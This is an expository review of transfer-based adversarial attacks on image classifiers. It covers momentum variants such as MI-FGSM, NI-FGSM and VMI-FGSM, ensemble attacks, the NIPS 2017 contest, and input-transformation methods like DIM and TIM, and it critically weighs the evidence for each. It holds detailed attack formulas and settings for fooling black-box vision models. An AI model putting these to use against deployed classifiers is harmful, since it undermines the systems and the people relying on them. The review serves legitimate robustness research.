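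The other explanation is that MI-FGSM changes the image more. The perturbation limit caps the change to each pixel value separately, so two attacks can obey the same limit and still differ in how much they change the image overall. A common measure of overall change is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the example, it is √(1 + 1/9) ε ≈ 1.05ε for I-FGSM and √2 ε ≈ 1.41ε for MI-FGSM, which is 34% larger. Dong and colleagues mention this possibility in one sentence, saying only that it "may be helpful".

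If momentum works by avoiding regions peculiar to the surrogate, it finds weaknesses that networks share. But if it works by enlarging the perturbation, it just uses more of the permitted perturbation size, which an attacker could do more directly.

### What the original tests establish

Dong and colleagues ran three tests to find out why momentum works, all with Inception v3 as the surrogate.

In the first experiment, they varied μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Success on each of the three targets rose to a single peak near μ = 1.0 and then fell. Since μ = 0 is I-FGSM and nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the momentum term causes the improvement. But it doesn't favour either explanation, because a larger μ makes both the steps steadier and the perturbation larger. It does show that the steps can be too steady. With a very large μ, the attack approaches FGSM, which is perfectly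 steady and transfers less well.

They also tuned μ on the same targets they reported results on, but this matters little. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the sweep for several momentum attacks with VGG-16 as the surrogate and found that a μ of 1.0 or 1.2 worked best.

The second test varied the number of steps from one to ten. With one step, both attacks are identical to FGSM. With more steps, I-FGSM transferred progressively less, while MI-FGSM's success rate stayed high. Dong and colleagues say this proves their argument about overfitting. That claim is too strong, because the step size is ε/T, so an attack with more steps has more chances to reverse direction and end up with a smaller perturbation. I-FGSM would therefore transfer less even if there were no pockets.

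MI-FGSM's stability also has limits that a ten-step test couldn't reveal. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, found that MI-FGSM and several of its relatives get worse when run for more steps, and attributes this to over-accumulated gradients. At μ = 1, the 50th gradient is one of 50 equally weighted terms, so it can hardly change the attack's direction. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) addresses the decline by shrinking the steps as the attack proceeds. This improved transfer and made performance more stable from step to step, although the gain was moderate for an attack whose momentum was already stable.

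In the third test, Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of successive perturbations, which is 1 if two steps point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average over the 1,000 images was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. In the worked example, the second and third steps have a cosine similarity of 0 for I-FGSM and 1 for MI-FGSM.

This confirms that momentum steadies the attack, but it isn't evidence that steadiness causes transfer. The formula makes the steadiness almost inevitable, since consecutive sums share all but one of their terms. A more direct test would check whether the I-FGSM examples that fail to transfer lie in small regions where only the surrogate errs, and whether MI-FGSM's examples don't.

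### Direction or size?

Perturbation size clearly affects transfer to some extent. When Dong and colleagues raised the perturbation limit from 1 to 40, success on ResNet-152 grew roughly in proportion for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen transfer rise sharply when they scaled up the same perturbations.

But size can't be the whole explanation. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full ε, so the L2 norm of its perturbation is about as large as the limit allows. MI-FGSM is bound by the same limit, yet it succeeded on Inception v4 48.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for FGSM. So where the gradients come from and how the attack combines them must also matter.

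The comparison between MI-FGSM and I-FGSM is harder to settle. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues limited the L2 norm of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. The attacks then follow the gradient itself, not its sign, and each step is one tenth of the limit long. When transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, the one-step version succeeded 41.0% of the time, the iterative version 39.9% and the momentum version 67.6%.

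This test does not ensure that the perturbations are the same size. Ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, only reach the limit if they all point the same way. If they were all perpendicular to each other, the attack would end at √10/10 of the limit, or about 32%. The iterative version is therefore likely to produce smaller perturbations than the momentum version here too. A fair test would scale each finished iterative perturbation up to the full limit and submit it again, but these experiments did not include one.

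Later papers have tended to keep the direction-based explanation. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022) describes momentum as a correlation over time that stabilises the updates, and adds a similar correlation between neighbouring pixels. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still credits momentum with stabilising the direction and escaping poor local optima.

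Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this question. They crafted adversarial examples on VGG-16 from 10,000 ImageNet images and averaged the success rates over a mix of convolutional networks and transformers. At the usual ten steps, I-FGSM averaged 36.1% and MI-FGSM 55.6%. When each attack ran at its own best setting, the averages were 51.6% and 56.7%, so the gap shrank from 19.5 percentage points to 5.1.

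Zhang and colleagues don't define these best settings next to the results. However, they found that I-FGSM transfers worse as it takes more steps, and in a separate experiment they gave it two steps and MI-FGSM five. Most of momentum's advantage over I-FGSM in this comparison therefore seems to come from running I-FGSM for too many steps. Ten steps became the convention because Dong and colleagues used ten. As a result, many later papers compare their attacks with I-FGSM at a poor setting.

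The result fits both explanations. With two steps, each pixel value changes by the full ε if the two signs agree and returns to where it started if they don't. I-FGSM then has fewer chances to follow odd gradients, but also fewer chances to cancel its own changes. Zhang and colleagues also found that steps somewhat larger than ε/T helped several momentum attacks. They suggest that larger steps skip over local optima, but larger steps also bring more pixel values to the limit.

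They propose a third explanation, that gradients close to the original image transfer best. If so, momentum would help because it keeps the early gradients, which I-FGSM discards. To test this, they gave the early gradients more influence by making the first steps larger and the later ones smaller. Across four such schedules, I-FGSM's score ranged only from 35.7% to 38.4%, compared with 36.1% originally. MI-FGSM did somewhat better, reaching 59.9% with the best schedule.

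Another of their experiments also supports the idea. They computed the gradients on a second copy of the image and applied them to the image under attack. The copy started with random noise and moved in small steps at first, so it stayed near the original for longer. This method raised I-FGSM's score to as much as 50.6%. The noise may account for part of the gain, since it makes the attack sample gradients from a wider area.

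### Looking ahead

Most of the attacks that followed kept the running sum and changed the point at which the attacker computes the gradient. The first important one, NI-FGSM, borrows a refinement of momentum known as Nesterov's accelerated gradient. MI-FGSM computes the gradient at the current image and then moves along the sum. NI-FGSM first takes a trial step along the old sum and computes the gradient there:

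$$\tilde{x}_t = x^*_t + \alpha \mu \, g_t$$

The attack then adds the gradient at this trial point to the sum as usual. If the old sum is about to carry the attack too far in some direction, this gradient can correct it one step earlier.

Taken literally, the formula makes the trial step tiny. Inception v3 takes images with 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so after division by the L1 norm, the average absolute entry of a gradient is 1/268,203. The trial step is meaningful only if the attacker scales the gradient up, for example by dividing by the mean of the absolute entries instead of their sum. This scaling doesn't affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the signs.

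In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that looking ahead along the most recent gradient worked better than looking ahead along the accumulated sum. They call this variant PI-FGSM, where "PI" stands for "pre-gradient guided momentum iterative". Other papers, including one by Zhang and colleagues, use the same name for an unrelated "patch-wise" attack.

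Their next attack, EMI-FGSM, or enhanced momentum, looks at many points instead of one. At each step it samples N points on a line through the current image, along the average gradient from the previous step:

$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x^*_t + c_i \, \bar{g}_{t-1}, \, y)$$

The coefficients cᵢ are evenly spaced between −7 and 7, so some points lie ahead of the image and others behind it. The attack normalises the average and adds it to the running sum. Wang, Lin and colleagues used 11 points. They got worse results when they sampled at random or along NI-FGSM's direction.

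They tested all of these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3 as the surrogate, a limit of 16/255, ten steps and μ = 1:

| Attack | Where the attacker computes the gradient | Gradients per image | Success on Inception v4 | Success on ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Original image | 1 | 25.7% | 24.5% |
| I-FGSM | Current image | 10 | 20.3% | 16.1% |
| MI-FGSM | Current image | 10 | 44.5% | 36.3% |
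| NI-FGSM | Ahead, along the accumulated sum | 10 | 51.9% | 41.0% |
| PI-FGSM | Ahead, along the last gradient | 10 | 60.2% | 49.0% |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 points along the last average gradient | 110 | 72.7% | 59.5% |

The first three rows show the same pattern that Dong and colleagues found. PI-FGSM improves on MI-FGSM with almost no extra computation. EMI-FGSM improves the results further, but it computes eleven times as many gradients, so the last row isn't a comparison at equal computation. That difference may not matter to an attacker with a single image and a good graphics card.

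PI-FGSM's success also makes it less likely that NI-FGSM works because of Nesterov's method. PI-FGSM replaces the accumulated sum with the last gradient, which should have hurt if the benefit came from Nesterov's particular scheme. The benefit may come just from computing the gradient somewhere other than the current image. Looking ahead along the sum didn't help on the three adversarially trained networks, where NI-FGSM succeeded 5.7% to 13.4% of the time and MI-FGSM 6.5% to 13.7%.

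### Variance tuning

VMI-FGSM, the best-known attack based on variance tuning, also uses gradients from around the current image, but samples them in all directions. Wang and colleagues, in their benchmark, define the quantity that gives the method its name as

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla_{x'} J(x', y)\big] - \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

where x' is a random point near x and 𝔼 is the average over such points. The name is confusing because V isn't a variance in the statistical sense. It is the difference between the average gradient of the neighbourhood and the gradient at its centre. The attack adds V to the current gradient before normalising it:

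$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y) + V}{\|\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y) + V\|_1}$$

Suppose the gradient at the current image is (0.7, −0.3) but the average over its neighbourhood is (0.6, 0.2). Then V is (−0.1, 0.5), and adding it to the gradient gives (0.6, 0.2). The correction removes the negative entry, which was specific to the current image.

In this example V comes from the current image, as in the benchmark's formula, so the sum is exactly the average gradient of the neighbourhood. Zhang and colleagues describe V as coming from the previous step. The sum then only approximates the average, because the neighbourhood has moved slightly since that step.

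Momentum averages gradients along the path of the attack. Variance tuning also averages them over the area around the path, which takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues used 20 extra samples for VMI-FGSM in their experiments. It scored 69.5% at ten steps, compared with 55.6% for MI-FGSM, and kept improving as the number of steps rose towards 20. They take this as a sign that variance tuning stabilises the direction well enough to escape poor maxima, which I-FGSM can't do with any number of steps.

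### A better start

MI-FGSM starts with no accumulated gradient, so its first few steps benefit little or not at all from momentum. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) call this problem "gradient elimination" in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*. They compared the gradients of different steps and found a cosine similarity close to zero without momentum. Accumulated gradients became similar after a few steps, but the similarity between steps 1 and 3 was almost 0.3 lower than between steps 8 and 10.

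Their solution is to run the attack twice:

1. Run MI-FGSM for a few preliminary steps, each several times larger than usual, so that the search covers a wider area.
2. Discard the altered image but keep the accumulated sum.
3. Start the real attack from the original image, with that sum as g₀ instead of zero.

The difference in similarity then fell below 0.1. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that larger steps in the attack itself can easily lead to overfitting, so they would not have the same effect. The preliminary run discards the altered image and keeps only the direction.

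Zhang and colleagues tested the method independently with five preliminary steps, and it helped some combinations of attack and surrogate but hurt others. On VGG-16, it raised MI-FGSM's average success from 55.6% to 60.7% but lowered NI-FGSM's from 57.4% to 56.9%. On DenseNet-121, it raised NI-FGSM's from 82.3% to 84.8% but lowered VMI-FGSM's from 88.5% to 85.5%. They got more consistent gains by starting five preliminary runs from random points near the image and averaging the sums. On VGG-16, this raised MI-FGSM to 64.4% and NI-FGSM to 64.8%.

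Wang, Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for making gradients agree, based on the same linear approximation of the loss as FGSM. Under that approximation, a step that follows the signs of one gradient raises the loss a lot if the gradient at the current point is similar, and hardly at all if the two are unrelated. The mathematics is sound, but it concerns the surrogate's loss. I-FGSM already fools the surrogate nearly every time, so an argument about raising that loss faster can't explain why momentum helps on a different network.

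### Analogy and derivation

Researchers borrowed both momentum and Nesterov's look-ahead by analogy with model training. Dong and colleagues make the analogy explicit at the end of their paper, comparing crafting an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data. Fooling the surrogates then corresponds to doing well on the training data, and transfer corresponds to doing well on new data. Since momentum usually helps trained models generalise, they find it reasonable that it should help adversarial examples transfer, and they expect other training tricks to help too.

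The analogy has been a productive source of ideas, but it is a weak explanation. Attacking one surrogate is like training on a single data point, and performance on one point is normally a poor guide to performance on new data. Theories of generalisation also usually assume that the training data and the new data come from the same distribution, but the surrogate and target models are not random draws from a shared distribution.

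Wang, Lin and colleagues developed enhanced momentum after noticing that MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM accumulate gradients from different points and all beat I-FGSM, so they tried accumulating gradients from many points at once. Global momentum initialisation was a response to a weakness observed in the early steps, supported by the argument about the surrogate's loss. The benchmark presents variance tuning as a correction to the gradient, not as the solution to a separately stated problem. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* points out that even the sign step, which all these attacks share, is an empirical choice in the iterative setting.

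Some later attacks do start from a new objective and derive their steps from it. Reverse adversarial perturbation, or RAP, is one that Wang and colleagues describe in their benchmark. It replaces the usual maximisation of the loss with

$$\max_{x^*} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_n} \; J(x^* + n, \, y)$$

where x* must still respect the perturbation limit. The inner part looks for the small disturbance n that lowers the loss the most. The outer part then looks for an image whose loss stays high despite that disturbance. A narrow pocket fails this test, because a small disturbance is enough to leave it. What passes is a flat region, where the loss is high at every nearby point.

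PGN penalises large gradients to find the same kind of region, since the loss changes little where the gradient is small. MEF, which had the highest average score of the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, searches for images around which the loss is flat and high even in the worst nearby regions.

Dong and colleagues described the idea of avoiding narrow pockets only in words, and these objectives turn it into something an attacker can compute. But J is still the surrogate's loss, and the formula doesn't include the target. The derivation shows how to find a flat region on the surrogate. It is still an assumption that other networks are more likely to err in such a region, and the evidence for it is again experimental.

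## Why does attacking several models at once help?

Momentum and its refinements are meant to keep an attack from exploiting the quirks of a single surrogate. An attacker can also use an ensemble attack, which looks for one change that fools several surrogates.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tried ensembles because targeted attacks on single models had failed to transfer. They took five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, and for each photograph they chose a wrong label with an unrelated meaning as the target. They made examples on one network at a time with Adam, a standard optimiser. The other networks misclassified 61% to 95% of the untargeted examples. The targeted examples produced the chosen label every time on the network they were made on, but at most 4% of the time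 on any other. Larger changes to the image didn't help.

They reasoned that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another one. To test this, they held out each network in turn and attacked the other four together:

| Held-out target | Targeted success, best single surrogate | Targeted success, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% |
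| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The ensemble examples changed the image more than the single-surrogate examples did, by a root mean square of about 30 compared with about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale. Size alone is unlikely to explain their success, since larger changes hadn't helped with one surrogate. In the untargeted test, the ensemble examples changed the image less, by about 17, and still fooled the held-out network 94% to 100% of the time. All of these changes are larger than the usual limit of 16 allows, so the success rates aren't comparable with most others in this literature.

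The attack worked best on the ResNets, each of which had two close relatives among the surrogates. GoogLeNet had none.

### What the models share

Liu and colleagues also compared the networks' gradients and found them almost perpendicular to each other. This is puzzling because an attack that follows one network's gradients can still fool another. The researchers also mapped the labels each network predicted on a plane through one photograph. The region with the correct label had nearly the same outline for all five networks, which may explain why attacks carry over. Inside that region, VGG-16 also had a small hole where it alone was wrong, the kind of pocket that momentum is supposed to avoid.

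In a similar map for a targeted example made without ResNet-101, the four surrogates' regions for the chosen label largely overlapped, and ResNet-101 had a smaller region with almost the same centre. These maps cover a single photograph, so they illustrate the hypothesis more than they test it.

Nearly perpendicular gradients can still have a small part in common, and averaging them makes that part a larger share of the result. As an invented example, suppose every model's gradient has length 1 and consists of a shared part of length 0.3 and a private part perpendicular to the shared part and to every other model's private part. Two such gradients have a cosine similarity of only 0.09. When an attacker averages several of them, the shared part keeps its length while the private parts partly cancel. The average's similarity to the gradient of a model outside the ensemble is then 0.16 with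 four surrogates, 0.23 with 16 and 0.28 with 64, and it can never exceed 0.3. This illustrates why extra surrogates could help and why each one might add less than the last. The calculation assumes that the private parts are unrelated, which is doubtful for two ResNets.

Attacking an ensemble doesn't always help. One-step targeted attacks transferred no better from an ensemble than from one model. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a one-step attack searches along a single line, where few labels occur. Even a whole plane in their maps contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels.

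### Three ways to combine models

An attacker with K surrogates needs a single loss to follow. Dong and colleagues compared three, which differ only in the stage at which they average the models. If model k has logits l_k, gives the true label the probability p_k(y | x) and has weight w_k, with the weights adding up to 1, the three losses are

$$J_{\text{logits}} = -\log \Big[\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, l_k(x)\Big)\Big]_y$$

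$$J_{\text{probabilities}} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, p_k(y \mid x)$$

$$J_{\text{losses}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log p_k(y \mid x)$$

With one model, all three reduce to the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The attacker runs I-FGSM or MI-FGSM on the combined loss as usual. The 2016 experiments averaged probabilities.

For the comparison, Dong and colleagues held out one of four ordinary networks and attacked the other three with equal weights, a limit of 16 and ten steps. The table gives the success rates of MI-FGSM on the held-out network, next to its best rate with only one of the other three as surrogate:

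| Held-out target | Best single surrogate | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities | Averaged losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.8% | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 62.1% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.9% | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

With averaged logits, the ensemble beats the best single surrogate by 18 to 22 percentage points. A real attacker wouldn't know which surrogate was best, so the practical gain is probably larger. The choice of what to average matters less, with 4 to 9 points between the best and worst options.

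Ensembles also help without momentum. I-FGSM with averaged logits succeeded 72.1% of the time against the held-out Inception v3, slightly more often than MI-FGSM did with any single surrogate.

Averaging logits gave the highest success rate against each of the four held-out models, whether the attack was FGSM, I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. Dong and colleagues present this as an empirical finding. They suggest that logits preserve more detail about each model's output, but they don't derive the advantage from theory.

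### Where each loss puts its effort

A small example with two equally weighted surrogates and two classes shows how the three losses differ. A model's margin is its logit for the true class minus its logit for the other class, so a negative margin means that the attack has fooled it. The first model has a margin of −4 and gives the true class a probability of 1.8%. The second is still correct, with a margin of 2 and a probability of 88.1%.

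To raise the combined loss, the attack has to lower the margins. The gradient of the combined loss is a weighted sum of the two models' margin gradients, and calculus gives the size of each weight:

| What the attacker averages | Formula for model k | Weight on the fooled model | Weight on the correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | w_k (1 − p̄) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Probabilities | w_k p_k (1 − p_k) / Σ w_j p_j | 0.02 | 0.12 |
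| Losses | w_k (1 − p_k) | 0.49 | 0.06 |

Here p̄ is 26.9%, the probability that corresponds to the average margin of −1. Only the ratio between the two weights affects the direction of a step, because the sign function discards the overall size. Averaging losses puts about eight times as much weight on the model that is already fooled, since its cross-entropy loss can rise without limit. Averaging probabilities puts about six times as much on the model that is not yet fooled, and averaging logits weights the two equally.

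We can't tell from this which loss should transfer best. Averaging probabilities concentrates the attack on the resisting model, which seems sensible, but it didn't transfer best. Pushing an image well past a surrogate's boundary can also help it transfer, as Szegedy and colleagues found when they enlarged their perturbations.

For targeted attacks, by contrast, averaging losses worked better than averaging probabilities for FatFingers, the team that came third in the targeted track of the NIPS 2017 contest. According to the team's account in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, averaged probabilities are harder to optimise because they tie all the models together inside one logarithm.

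The two-class example supports the same conclusion. Suppose one surrogate gives the chosen label a probability of 98.2% and the other gives it 0.25%. Averaging probabilities gives the first model a weight of 0.018 and the second 0.0025, so the attack mostly works on the model it has already fooled. Averaging losses gives the first a weight of 0.009 and the second 0.50. In a classifier with 1,000 labels, an arbitrary target label usually starts with a probability near zero, so this situation should be common. FatFingers didn't report a comparison with averaged logits.

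### The NIPS 2017 competition

The contest was a large test of ensemble attacks against models that other people had built. Google Brain organised it and ran 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks against 107 defences, using 5,000 unpublished images and perturbation limits from 4 to 16. An attack scored a point each time it beat a defence on an image, and its final score was roughly the share of possible points it won.

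Dong and colleagues won the untargeted track with 78.2%, compared with 34.6% for the best baseline, FGSM. They ran MI-FGSM for ten steps on a weighted average of the logits of eight networks. Seven networks had a weight of 13.8% each, and the eighth, an adversarially trained Inception v3, had a weight of 3.4%.

They won the targeted track with 40.2%. For limits below 8, they attacked an ordinary Inception v3, weighted 1/3, and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, weighted 2/3. For larger limits, they weighted those two at 4/11 each and added three other adversarially trained networks at 1/11 each. They set the weights by hand and give no rule for choosing them.

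The targeted score is weak evidence of transfer. The winners reported that they had observed no transfer of targeted examples, so they attacked several commonly used networks directly. Many of their points probably came from defences that used the same public networks. In a test in their paper, MI-FGSM produced the chosen label on ordinary held-out networks only 11.4% to 17.6% of the time, even with six surrogates and a perturbation limit of 48, three times the contest's maximum.

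Overlap between surrogates and targets also inflates the untargeted score. The organisers used the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 from Tramèr and colleagues as a baseline defence, and the winning attack's ensemble included that network. The second-placed defence was the same network with random resizing and padding in front of it. Tramèr and colleagues describe the entries as non-interactive black-box attacks, which is accurate in that no attack could query a defence.

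*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) later reran the winning configuration on six targets and reported an average success rate of 66.4%. Three of the six targets belonged to the attacked ensemble, so the average mixes white-box attacks with real transfer. When plain I-FGSM attacked the same ensemble, it succeeded 96.4% to 99.0% of the time on those three targets, but only 14.0% to 35.6% of the time on the other three, which were top defences from the contest.

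Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, averaged the gradients of the models' losses with equal weights. His untargeted entry scored 77.7%, half a point behind the winner. It also altered the image at random before computing each gradient, so the two scores aren't a clean comparison of losses and logits. Huang noticed that the attack gained little from ordinary networks it had already fooled, so he removed them from later steps. He found the schedule for removing them by trial and error on the contest's development images.

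The two leading entries differed far more in their worst results. Against the defence that best resisted each attack, the winning entry succeeded on 13.6% of images and Huang's on 34.1%.

### Surrogates as training data

Dong and colleagues compare adding surrogates to training a model on more data, which usually helps it generalise. This explains in general terms why an ensemble beats a single model, but most of the conditions that make the argument work for ordinary training are missing here.

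ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, while the winning attack used only eight surrogates. Those eight were also similar, since nearly all belonged to the Inception family and all were trained on ImageNet. If several surrogates share a quirk that the target lacks, averaging preserves it. Eight similar networks may therefore help no more than a much smaller number of independent ones.

The attacker also chooses the surrogates, usually from models that are available to download. Because the surrogates aren't a random sample, low loss on them doesn't statistically imply low loss on the target.

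Tests by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who came fourth in the contest's defence track, show that more surrogates can be worse if they are the wrong kind. He used an ordinary Inception v4 as the held-out target and a different attack method, with a limit of 16:

| Surrogates | Success on Inception v4 |
|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 42.50% |
| Seven ordinary networks | 80.63% |
| Four adversarially trained networks | 21.88% |
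| Five ordinary and four adversarially trained networks | 62.50% |

Attacking the four adversarially trained networks together worked less well than attacking one ordinary network alone. The mixed ensemble was larger than the ensemble of only ordinary networks but less successful, although it also lacked two of the ordinary networks, including VGG-16. How many surrogates are useful seems to depend on how well they represent the target.

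### Getting more from a few models

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so some methods make variants of one. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2018) take a trained network, randomly switch off units (dropout) and randomly rescale the connections that let a signal skip a layer. Each random setting gives a slightly different "ghost" network. The attack uses a new ghost at each step instead of averaging many, so it needs little more computation than an ordinary iterative attack. But all the ghosts share the same weights, which limits how different they can be. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak performance of this kind of ensemble in their benchmark to limited diversity.

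More Bayesian Attack draws its surrogates from a probability distribution over a network's weights. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the data almost as well. A Bayesian posterior assigns each set a probability based on how well it fits the data and on prior assumptions. More Bayesian Attack estimates this distribution in a single round of further training, samples several sets of weights and maximises their average loss. This fits the training analogy more closely, because the surrogates are now random draws. However, they are all versions of the attacker's network, and the target may have a different architecture.

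LGV (large geometric vicinity) gets its variety more simply. It continues training the surrogate with a high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving, and saves copies along the way. The attack uses these copies one at a time, in random order.

Other methods keep ordinary surrogates but change how the attack combines them. AdaEA replaces hand-set weights with weights it adjusts during the attack, and tries to reduce conflict between the models' gradients. SMER learns the weights by reinforcement learning. SVRE doesn't change the weights, but corrects the average gradient for the variation between models. AdaEA and SMER in effect automate what Huang did when he removed models that his attack had already fooled. Wang and colleagues conclude that such adjustments beat equal weights, but their average scores mostly don't support this, as a later section explains.

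The common-weakness attack, CWA, tries to find an image that lies near a good solution for every surrogate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a different team from the one behind the 2016 paper, give its objective for a targeted attack with T surrogates as

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \Big[ L\big(f_i(p_i), y\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} (x - p_i)^{\top} H_i \, (x - p_i) \Big]$$

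where y is now the label the attacker wants. The point p_i is the solution for model i that lies closest to the current image x, and H_i is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around it. The second term is the extra loss that model i suffers because the attacker has to submit x and not p_i.

For a single pixel value, with a curvature of 10 and a distance of 0.2 between x and p_i, this extra loss is ½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.2. Halving the curvature reduces it to 0.1, and halving the distance instead reduces it to 0.05. One component of CWA therefore searches for flat regions, and another brings the models' solutions closer together by making their gradients agree. As with RAP, transfer to the target remains an assumption.

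### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Most ensemble attacks used fewer than ten models. *Scaling Laws* collected 64 pretrained surrogates, from AlexNet to vision transformers, and drew random ensembles that doubled in size from 1 to 64. The seven targets were Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts, which differ in architecture from the surrogates. The test was demanding because the attacks were targeted and the perturbation limit was 8/255, half the usual one. It used 100 images, with cat, car, ship, deer and bird as the target labels. The attack ran for 40 steps and combined CWA with a method that alters the image's frequencies before computing each gradient.

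The success rate rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of surrogates T:

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Every doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, but the first doubling takes only one extra model, while going from 32 surrogates to 64 takes 32. At 64 surrogates and 40 steps, the attacker needs at least 2,560 gradients per image, compared with 10 for a standard MI-FGSM attack on one surrogate.

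For a given target label, the slope α depended on the target model and was the same for models with the same architecture. The constant C also varied with the attack's settings. Untargeted attacks followed the same pattern, but only at a perturbation limit of 2/255, because at larger limits their success rate soon reached 100%. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because its logarithm would eventually give a success rate above 100%.

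The line is also approximate. The reported mean squared errors of 0.0023 to 0.0040 correspond to typical errors of about 5 to 6 percentage points. Results varied most for small ensembles, where the choice of models mattered a lot.

The paper also proves that the ensemble's solution approaches the best possible one as T grows, if the surrogates are drawn independently at random from the population of models under attack. The team acknowledges that its surrogates don't strictly meet this condition, because they and the targets are all public models pretrained on ImageNet. The logarithmic rule is therefore an observation about such models and doesn't follow from the proof. It is unclear whether the slope would be as steep for a target trained on private data.

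The gain also depended on the attack. As the ensemble grew to 30 models, MI-FGSM's average gradient shrank towards zero, which the team attributes to conflict between the models' gradients. They say this eventually stops the optimisation, but MI-FGSM divides each gradient by its own size and then uses only the signs, so a small average needn't stop it. More likely, a step in the average direction does little to fool any single model when the models' gradients are nearly perpendicular. MI-FGSM's success rate still rose with the number of surrogates, but it stayed below that of the methods designed to reduce the conflict and didn't follow the straight line.

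## What other tricks were found in the same way?

Attackers have tried many other ways to stop an adversarial example from fitting its surrogate too closely. They transform the image before computing each gradient, alter the surrogate, replace the loss, or look for images where the loss stays high nearby. Most of these attacks keep the MI-FGSM loop and change only the gradient it uses.

### Resizing and shifting the image

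*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* applies data augmentation to the attack. Data augmentation is a standard remedy for overfitting in which a network trains on resized, cropped or rotated copies of its images. In the paper's diverse inputs method (DIM), the attacker transforms the image with probability 0.5 at each step, enlarging it from 299 × 299 to a random size of up to 329 × 329 and placing it at a random position in a 330 × 330 frame of zeros. The attacker then backpropagates through the resizing to get the gradient for the original pixel values.

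DIM uses random resizing and padding, which five of its developers had already used as a defence because it makes many adversarial examples harmless. An example that still works after such changes should depend less on the exact position of each pixel. The team also tried rotation and flipping, but kept resizing and padding because it produced the examples that transferred best.

With a perturbation limit of 15, I-FGSM examples crafted on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 14.8% of the time. DIM raised this to 35.5%, momentum alone to 36.6%, and the two together to 63.9%. The combined gain of 49 percentage points is larger than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two methods' effects don't simply overlap.

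Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, started from an observation about defended models. Heatmaps of the image regions that matter most to a classifier looked similar for three ordinary networks but different for four defended ones. They reasoned that an ordinary attack concentrates on the surrogate's own regions, and that an example which works on many shifted copies of the image should depend on them less. Their translation-invariant method, TIM, therefore maximises

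$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, J\big(T_{ij}(x^*), y\big)$$

where T with the subscript ij shifts the image by i and j pixels along its two dimensions, and the weights w are smaller for larger shifts. Shifts of up to 7 pixels each way give 15 × 15 = 225 copies, so an exact calculation would need 225 gradients per step. TIM gets by with one:

1. By the chain rule, the gradient for one shifted copy is the gradient computed at that copy, shifted back by the same amount.
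2. TIM assumes that the gradient computed at the shifted copy is almost the same as the gradient g computed at the unshifted image.
3. The sum then becomes a weighted average of shifted versions of g. This is a convolution, W ∗ g, where the kernel W is a 15 × 15 grid of the weights.

In practice, the attacker computes one ordinary gradient and blurs it. Suppose three neighbouring entries of the gradient are 2, −1 and 2, and the kernel is ¼, ½, ¼. The middle entry becomes 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, so its sign changes to match its neighbours. Momentum has a similar effect across iterations when earlier gradients outweigh a single odd one.

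Step 2 doesn't follow from the translation invariance of convolutional networks (their ability to recognise an object wherever it appears), which Dong, Pang and colleagues use to justify it. If the loss were exactly the same for every shifted copy, the gradient would move with the image. Shifting it back would recover g each time, and averaging 225 copies of g would change nothing. TIM blurs the gradient only because it relies on the assumption that the gradient stays where it is. The researchers checked that small shifts barely change the loss, but this doesn't show that the gradient stays unchanged. The benefit may come from the blur itself.

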